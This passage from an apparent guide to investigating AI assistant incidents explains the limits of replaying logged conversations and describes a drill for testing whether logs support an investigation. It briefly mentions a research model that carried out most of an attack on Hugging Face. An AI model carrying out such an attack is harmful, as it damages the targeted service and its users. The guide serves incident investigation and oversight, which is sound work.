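Investigators can learn much less about the user from a replay. The woman wrote her message at turn 5 after receiving the original reply. If the assistant had told her to ask her doctor, she might never have skipped the dose or written the message that the investigator feeds to the model. Replaying one step is therefore fairly safe, but for later turns someone has to invent her answers, and the result depends partly on what they invent.

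Because the model chooses words partly at random, a single rerun proves almost nothing. A model that gives a harmful answer 30 per cent of the time has a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) of giving none in three attempts. A company that "could not reproduce" a complaint in three tries may therefore have been lucky. If the log is intact, failing to reproduce a reply suggests only that the reply was unusual, and is no reason to doubt the log.

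The model may also no longer be available. METR could not run the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it as a sensible precaution. Running a newer model instead shows only how the newer model behaves. A company that rents its model should ask how long each version will remain available, and carry out any replay before the version it used is withdrawn.

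When replaying an agent's run, the investigator should supply the stored results of its tool calls rather than let the agent repeat the calls. A web page may have changed since the incident, and an agent with working tools could resend a harmful email.

### A drill with an old conversation

A company can test whether its log is good enough before an incident happens. It gives two or three people the log of a past conversation that it has already investigated thoroughly but they know nothing about. They must build a timeline and answer questions written in advance, without questioning the engineers or looking at the earlier findings. An observer notes how long each answer takes.

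With the homework conversation, the results might be:

| Question | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| In what order did the 14 turns happen? | Correct | 15 minutes |
| What standing instruction did the assistant have? | Correct | 40 minutes |
| Where did the conversation begin to go wrong? | Turn nine; the first investigators chose turn eight | 2 hours |
| Did the boy see the reply at turn twelve? | Wrong; the team assumed that every reply reached the screen | 10 minutes |
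| Who saw the alert, and what did they decide? | Unanswered | 3 hours |

The quick wrong answer is the most worrying result, because in a real investigation nobody would have gone back to check it. To address this, the company should add a field for what appeared on the screen. To address the unanswered question, it should make reviewers record their decisions. The disagreement over which turn started the incident may not need fixing if both teams can explain their choice.

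The organiser can make the drill harder by removing one record from the copy without telling the team. If nobody notices, the checks for missing turns aren't working, or people aren't using them. Ideally, the conversation should be almost old enough for deletion, since complaints often arrive late. Some drills should also include an agent's run, because its log will be much longer and harder to read. After fixing the faults, the company should repeat the exercise with a different conversation and different people.
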